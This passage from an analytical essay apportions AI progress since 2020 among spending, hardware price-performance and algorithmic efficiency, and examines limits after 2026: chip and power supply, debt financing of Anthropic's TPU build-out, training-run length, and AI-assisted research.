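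In one well-documented case, cheaper hardware contributed the most. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) compares the training of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with a 2024 replication by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The original training run cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's cost $672. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction and fewer operations for a threefold one. The post attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to better use of the chips.

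The hardware figure is probably too high, because it uses a peak speed for the H100 that is twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. At the ordinary speed, hardware accounts for a factor of about 5.5 and better use of the chips for about four. Hardware still contributed more than the saving in operations. But this comparison covers only one small model, and the original number of operations is uncertain by a factor of about three.

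The same post finds faster algorithmic progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. From GPT-2 in 2019 onward, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, or 2.2 counting better data and better use of data. Some of the winning tricks work only on small networks, so the contest may overstate the gains for large models. It also misses methods whose advantage grows with scale.

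### Spending or algorithms?

First place depends almost entirely on the estimate for algorithms. The next table keeps spending at 3.5× a year and price-performance at 1.43×, and changes only the algorithmic rate:

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth in a year | Basis | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | Whitfill's correction for selection bias | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 1.57× | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 61% | 17% | 22% |
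| 2.2× | NanoGPT speedrun, with data | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| 3× | Standard estimate | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 4× | Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 6× | Central estimate from the 2025 capability scale | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 50× | Upper end of Ho's interval | 23% | 6% | 71% |

Algorithms contribute more than spending if they improve by more than 3.5× a year, and more than spending and hardware combined if they improve by more than 5×. The standard estimate is just below 3.5×, and Amodei's guess, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, is just above it. As the head of Anthropic, Amodei can see methods that outside researchers cannot, but his number is only rough.

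Uncertainty about spending can also change whether spending or algorithms contributed more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Dividing by the 1.43× yearly improvement in hardware price-performance gives spending growth of 2.8× to 4.2× a year. At the low end, algorithms contributed more than spending even with the standard estimate of 3× a year for algorithmic progress.

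Ho's guess has an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, his guess implies roughly 80% odds that algorithms have improved faster than spending has grown, and roughly 70% odds that they have outpaced spending and hardware combined. These odds reflect one researcher's judgement about a field with poor data, and they assume that the growth in spending is known exactly.

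The guess also fits recent years better than the whole period, because it includes post-training and Ho is unsure how fast efficiency grew before post-training became important. He thinks progress may have accelerated. If efficiency grew 3× a year for the four years from 2020 and 10× a year for the next two, after reasoning models appeared, it grew by an average of 4.5× a year. The shares would then be about 40% for spending, 11% for hardware and 48% for algorithms. It therefore seems most likely that algorithms have contributed slightly more than spending since 2020, though the evidence is too weak to rule out that spending contributed more.

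### Why published splits disagree

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, divides progress evenly between compute and algorithms in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, estimating that each grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2×) a year. He puts Moore's law at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade and attributes the much faster growth of compute to "mammoth investment". These figures imply that spending accounts for roughly 35–40% of progress, hardware for 10–15% and algorithms for 50%.

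His rate of algorithmic progress is almost the standard one. Algorithms get a larger share mainly because he assumes slower compute growth than the 5× a year that Epoch AI measures for language models. With Epoch's rate, algorithms' share would be 42%.

Aschenbrenner gets a different split by comparing particular models. He estimates that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute rose 3,000- to 10,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency 10- to 100-fold, which makes the algorithmic share 20–37%. GPT-2 was a fairly small experiment and GPT-3 used a whole data centre, so this period includes a jump in compute that developers could make only once. He suggests that algorithms contributed about half of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, based on the two models costing about the same to use at release, which is indirect evidence about training.

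His split also excludes gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which includes training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and giving models tools. He thinks these gains are roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithmic efficiency. If they count as algorithmic gains, algorithms may account for most of the progress.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, estimated in May 2025 that software accounted for 55% of progress. He based this on growth of 6.3× a year in software and 4.5× in compute. He had first put software growth at about 4× from existing estimates, which would have made its share 48%, but raised the rate because some algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs.

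*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same effect, because 88% of the algorithmic gain it estimates depends on scale. If 88% of the standard 3× algorithmic gain were credited to spending and hardware instead, the shares since 2020 would be about 74% for spending, 21% for hardware and 5% for algorithms.

This calculation is extreme because larger runs would not have brought those gains without the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. It also applies a result for 2012 to 2023 to a later period. But better data alone could not settle the disagreement with Lifland, because when a gain requires both an invention and a larger budget, how much credit each gets is partly a matter of convention.

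Other studies divide up performance instead of effective compute. Ho and colleagues' figure of 5–40% for algorithms is a share of performance, as is the 25–70% they report from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition. Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale. These were the best models in the first and last parts of their data.

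Yet their estimate of algorithmic progress is close to the standard one. They find that methods shared across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last parts of their data, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is 3.5× a year. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the gain over the same period was 11-fold. Compute still has the largest share because the training compute of the top models in their data rose almost 5,000-fold over that time, or roughly 200× a year, while the world's largest training runs grew about 5× a year.

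Part of that rise comes from using Llama 2 70B as the starting point, since GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and used about 25 times as much compute. The estimate for GPT-4.5 also looks too high, because 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B would be about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as the largest known training run. If the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is combined with compute growth of 5× a year, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, close to the split in the table.

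The shares also depend on the period measured. In the year before February 2026, Ho saw capabilities improve without much growth in training compute. For a year like that, the share formula attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms, even if spending dominated the years before. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Between these two models, the combined share of spending and hardware is negative, and the share of algorithms is above 100%.

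Part of the recent improvement may also come from spending that none of these splits counts. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up around the time developers began to use more compute for each answer, more reinforcement learning and models that reason in text. Three of its four measures show the acceleration, but a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools does not. Longer answers cost more to produce but add nothing to the cost of training. When they raise a benchmark score, estimates based on training compute count the improvement as algorithmic progress, even though part of it came from spending more to run the model.

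## After 2026: Which of the three can keep growing

Spending is the least able of the three to keep growing at its recent pace. The leading developers have multiplied their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they can do that for only a few more years. Hardware can probably keep improving at a modest rate. Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling, but its growth may depend on growth in compute, so a slowdown in spending could slow it too. AI systems that do part of the research could speed it up.

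### How long developers can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled that year, while the world's stock had tripled. A developer that keeps up those rates increases its share by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33), and the time left follows from:

> years until the share reaches 100% = log(100% ÷ share now) ÷ log(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

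A 20% share would double in 2.4 years, pass 80% within five and reach 100% after 5.6. These times may be too long, because sales of new capacity have grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024 and growth in the stock should move towards that rate. The years in the table start from the end of 2025. The last row groups the five largest developers together at 45% of the total, since Epoch AI thinks they had somewhat less than half.

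| Share at the end of 2025 | World stock grows 3× a year | World stock grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 45% (five developers) | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |

In practice growth would slow earlier, because frontier developers will have to compete for chips with smaller developers and with other uses, such as social-media feeds and image generators. The last row is the least certain, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows whether their frontier groups are growing 4× a year.

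AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* divided growth in a similar way. It projected that the leading company's compute would rise 40-fold by December 2027, while the world's stock of compute grew about tenfold. The company's share of that stock would therefore have to grow about fourfold, which accounts for 38% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A company that has most of the world's chips can't increase its share fourfold again.

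After that, developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year. If chips improve 1.3× to 1.5× a year, that spending buys 2.2 to 2.6 times as much new capacity each year. Growth of 4× would require capital expenditure to rise 2.7× to 3.1× a year, well above the "more than doubling" in Epoch AI's essay. From $1 trillion in 2027, even the lower rate would bring capital expenditure to about $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than half of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI first speeds up the whole economy dramatically.

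Carey in 2018 and Lohn and Musser in 2022 also worked out when budgets would have to stop growing, and training compute kept rising long after the dates they gave. But they extrapolated much faster growth from much smaller budgets. The new argument starts from spending that is already almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. Its weak point is the timing, because the shares are rough estimates and the growth rates cover only two years.

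Even if capital spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, eventually at about the rate at which chips improve. The largest training run could also grow for a while by taking chips from other work. OpenAI could have matched Grok 4's training with under 4% of its 2025 computing capacity, so raising that share to 20% would allow a run five times as large without new chips.

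### Who lends the money, and who loses it

Revenue has so far kept up with costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. It also notes that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow more than 100% a year. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from $40 billion in 2026, it would exceed $1 trillion in 2029.

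Developers can borrow to spend ahead of their revenue. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. It buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments cover the interest and principal. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most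 of the debt but lends none of the money.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Place in the queue for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom makes up what they are still owed, reportedly to a maximum of $29 billion. B investors get whatever is left after that. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all the money drawn and none of it repaid:

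| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $25 billion | $5 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The middle row shows roughly what the racks would be worth after a year if they lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume. Broadcom therefore carries most of the risk in a serious failure. The guarantee also makes the loan cheaper for Anthropic. At the B rate, the A2 debt would cost $660 million more a year, although part of that difference arises because A2 investors are repaid before B investors.

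The buildings have separate loans. Project companies at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still see considerable risk and are charging 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York State.

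Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The B debt is the best evidence for this, because its investors relied on Anthropic's credit and the chips' resale value, without a guarantee. But it is only 13% of the chip loan. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At about $35 billion a gigawatt, the chips would need roughly $700 billion of debt. Guaranteeing the same share of it would take about $600 billion in guarantees, roughly twenty times the current $29 billion, and lenders may not trust a guarantee that large.

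Broadcom earns money when Anthropic leases more TPUs, but under the guarantee it owes money if Anthropic can't pay for them. A fall in demand for AI would therefore cut Broadcom's sales and trigger its guarantees at the same time, so easy borrowing in 2026 is weak evidence that borrowing will still be easy in 2029. Debt lets spending grow faster for now, but it would also make spending fall more sharply if revenue fell short of expectations.

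### Money that can't buy chips yet

Prices help show whether money or physical supply is the tighter limit. If developers were short of money, chips would go unsold and rents would fall. In 2026 the opposite happened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that its Trainium2 chips were nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved much of the capacity of Trainium4, due in 2027, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. All three large makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 output. When supply is this tight, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices. A developer that doubles its rental budget while rents rise 30% gets only 1.54 times as much compute.

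Chip supply can still jump when new production arrives, as Broadcom's TPU shipments did in 2026. But a new chip or memory factory takes years to build, so a shortage can last beyond the budget period in which buyers discover it.

Chips then need a building with power. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock and no powered buildings ready for them. A suitable site needs land, permits, electrical equipment and a large grid connection, and few developers have all of these. Anthropic's programme therefore uses several builders in different power markets at once, because it can't wait for one company to prepare every site.

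OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from the earlier rate of 3× a year. More efficient chips would provide more compute per watt, so OpenAI's compute could still more than triple each year.

Data centre capacity also limits training runs that use a single site. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is 3.3× a year, slower than the 5× a year at which frontier training compute has grown since 2020. To keep up the faster pace, developers would have to train across several sites, run for longer or get more out of each chip.

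For the next year or two, chips, memory and data centers with power seem to limit spending more than the supply of loans does. Later in the decade, the amount of money needed becomes the problem.

### Which hardware gains can run out

Four kinds of change have let a dollar buy more computing, and they have very different futures.

A new manufacturing process fits more transistors on the same area of silicon, so a chip can do more multiplications at once. Denser chips are the oldest source of progress and the one most likely to continue, but each generation of factories costs more than the last, which offsets part of the gain. Transistors also can't shrink indefinitely.

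**Shorter numbers.** Halving the length of the numbers a chip multiplies roughly doubles the operations it can perform, because a circuit for 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers. Developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and are moving to 8, and the newest chips also offer 4. After that, the length can be halved only twice more, to a single bit, and training may fail well before then. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips performs 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 50% more than a GB200 rack, but both racks read data from memory at the same speed. A developer whose training needs longer numbers, or is limited mainly by memory speed, gains much less than 50%.

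Chip makers join several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one package, so data travel a shorter distance. This reduces the time spent waiting for data and lets a product grow beyond the largest piece of silicon that a factory can print. It improves peak operations per dollar less, because a package with twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make. Memory is already the largest part of the component cost, and a shortage can raise its price.

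**Margins.** When competition forces a chip maker to accept less profit, buyers get more computing for their money without any technical change. Even if every buyer gained the 2.5-fold advantage of Google's in-house TPU v6e, spreading that gain over five years would multiply computing per dollar by only 1.2 a year, and then the gain would stop. Rising chip rental prices in 2026 suggest that margins were increasing instead.

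The underlying rate is therefore probably closer to the 1.3× a year between the A100 and the GB300 than to the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. At 1.3× a year, a dollar would buy about 14 times as much computing after ten years. Hardware looks like the steadiest and slowest of the three factors.

### Why runs will stop getting longer

Some of the growth in spending came from training for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months. If training time keeps growing 1.4× a year, frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

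This is because a developer largely commits to its hardware and methods when a run begins. In a simple model, the hardware and methods available at the start of a run improve 3.8× a year, and all runs must finish on the same day. An 18-month run has twice as much time as a nine-month run, but it starts nine months earlier with hardware and methods that are 2.7 times worse, so it ends with 74% as much effective compute. A run of four and a half months starts with better technology but has too little time, and ends with 82% as much as the nine-month run. In this model, the best length in years is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement, which gives nine months for 3.8×.

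If progress slowed to 2.5× a year, the best length for a training run would rise to 13 months, because a developer would lose less by starting early.

If run length stops growing and nothing replaces it, yearly growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6×, and yearly growth in the cost of a run falls from 3.5× to 2.5×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at the same time, which would add to the demand for large sites and power.

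### If experiments need ever more compute

Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and the tests use compute. Whitfill and colleagues put this into a model in which progress depends on the compute available for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find:

> growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. As efficiency rises, the same experiments bring a smaller percentage gain, so compute for experiments must keep growing to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency equals λ ÷ β times that of experimental compute.

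With compute growing 4× a year and efficiency 3.5×, the ratio λ ÷ β is about 0.9. If compute growth then fell to 2× a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth would fall to about 1.9×. Effective compute would grow less than fourfold a year, down from 14-fold. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

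Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI models would then complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years rather than four, because that milestone is further off on any path and more of the progress towards it would happen while spending grows slowly.

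The model predicts that, whatever the algorithms, time horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, this roughly holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the line flattens at the highest levels of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive. It also tests only how compute affects capability, not whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. Compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly in those years, so the steady trends can't show which mattered more.

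More recent data fit the model less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period. If compute growth of 4× a year produces a seven-month doubling, a four-month doubling would need growth of about 11×. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4× a year, so its compute has grown about 6× a year if chips improve 1.5× a year. Something else must have helped, such as the arrival of reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 projection also came before the revenue growth and borrowing of 2026, so the forecast's dates are more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as predictions.

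### If old inventions need ever larger runs

Scale dependence is a second link, because gains that come only from larger runs stop when runs stop growing. Forethought uses an estimate, from research on the origin of algorithmic progress, that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If training compute had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, the same inventions would have raised it only 155-fold. At that fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven, or grows 1.9× a year instead of 3.3×. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so the rate without it would be far lower.

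The first figure is much larger than the 3,360× in the paper's current version, which covers a different period, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable. The effect could be stronger for mixture-of-experts networks. The paper treats their twofold gain as the same at every scale, but two other studies found gains of 7× and 20× that grow with compute. For reinforcement learning, Forethought finds only suggestive evidence of the effect. A model must succeed at some tasks before a developer can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving sooner.

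This does not settle what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Past progress at constant compute was slower than it looked, which suggests that progress would slow. But larger runs may have opened up new kinds of improvement that researchers have barely begun to explore. In that case, developers could keep finding gains for some time without scaling further, though we can't estimate from past data how many gains are left.

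In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates measured progress but argues that the effect is small in the figures AI companies probably use themselves. A "software intelligence explosion" is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without more computing hardware. Whether it happens depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If r is above 1, each round of progress makes the next one faster.

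Davidson illustrates the measurement with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports a gain of 3.3×. If it had used only 10²⁵ operations with the 2026 algorithms, it would have trained a weaker model, which the 2025 algorithms could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the ordinary method overstates progress by about 30%, far less than the error from comparing today's models with an LSTM.

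That is a good answer for a company that updates its baseline every year, but not for the public estimates, most of which fit one trend through many years of models. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the point. His argument has no bearing on the need for experimental compute.

### When AI systems do part of the research

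If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, algorithms might improve faster even while growth in compute slows. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration at the time. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

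The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4× when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders therefore can't check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks, which is the claim that matters most for the years after 2026.

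If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, which is growth of 81×. If training compute still grows 3×, algorithms must supply the other 27×, three times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts the required speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 if AI is only part of the cause.

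She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output depends on the square root of each. To speed up algorithms 2 to 3 times with the same compute, researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. She thinks the figure may now be nearer 10, because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

With more compute for experiments, a given acceleration in software progress would require a smaller increase in labour. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that AI therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour and research compute both quadruple,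 progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra compute, labour would have to rise more than 12-fold to achieve this. On this view, automated research increases the demand for chips, and a chip shortage would slow it too.

Tadepalli's earlier paper examines whether the process could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and people. AI systems would have to take over a growing share of research tasks, and each chip would have to do more work on the tasks AI systems can already perform. Each doubling of research effort must produce more than one doubling in both. The paper estimates 3.45 doublings for the spread to new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the growth of algorithmic efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all other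 inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The 49% comes from a model that includes only the compute for running AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to such an explosion. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite simplification by assuming that experiments need only compute, so extra AI labour adds nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two models, but the public data don't show where.

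### Growth of 1.55× a year

Eli Lifland projected in May 2025 that training compute would grow 4.5× a year until 2027, and that growth would then slow to 1.55× between 2028 and 2031. If the growth factor falls by the same proportion each year, compute rises 4.5×, 3.2×, 2.2× and 1.55× in those four years, or 49-fold in total. At a constant 4.5× a year, it would rise 410-fold.

With chip price-performance improving 1.43× a year, growth of 1.55× a year would mean spending rises only 8% a year.

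How this changes effective compute depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table starts from the standard rate of 3× a year. The third row slows algorithmic progress in proportion to compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, and the last row triples the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress, as in the worked example for Anthropic.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Time for a 1,000-fold rise |
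|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 1.55× | 3× | 4.7× | 4.5 years |
| Algorithms slow with compute | 1.55× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 9 years |
| AI research triples the rate for algorithms | 1.55× | 27× | 42× | 1.8 years |

In the second row, algorithms account for just over 70% of the growth in effective compute, hardware for 23% and spending for 5%. Lifland's own estimate for software, 6.3× a year, gives higher totals but the same pattern. With this estimate, effective compute grows 28× a year before the slowdown, then 9.8× if software keeps improving at that rate and 2.7× if it slows with compute.

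The last row is an extreme case, because it assumes that a speed-up seen at one company while its compute was growing fast would continue after that growth slowed. The second row isn't a cautious default either. For algorithms to keep improving 3× a year, AI systems would have to make up for slower growth in both the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. Lifland expected growth in the number of frontier researchers, adjusted for quality, to fall from about 50% a year to 10% once investment reached its limits.
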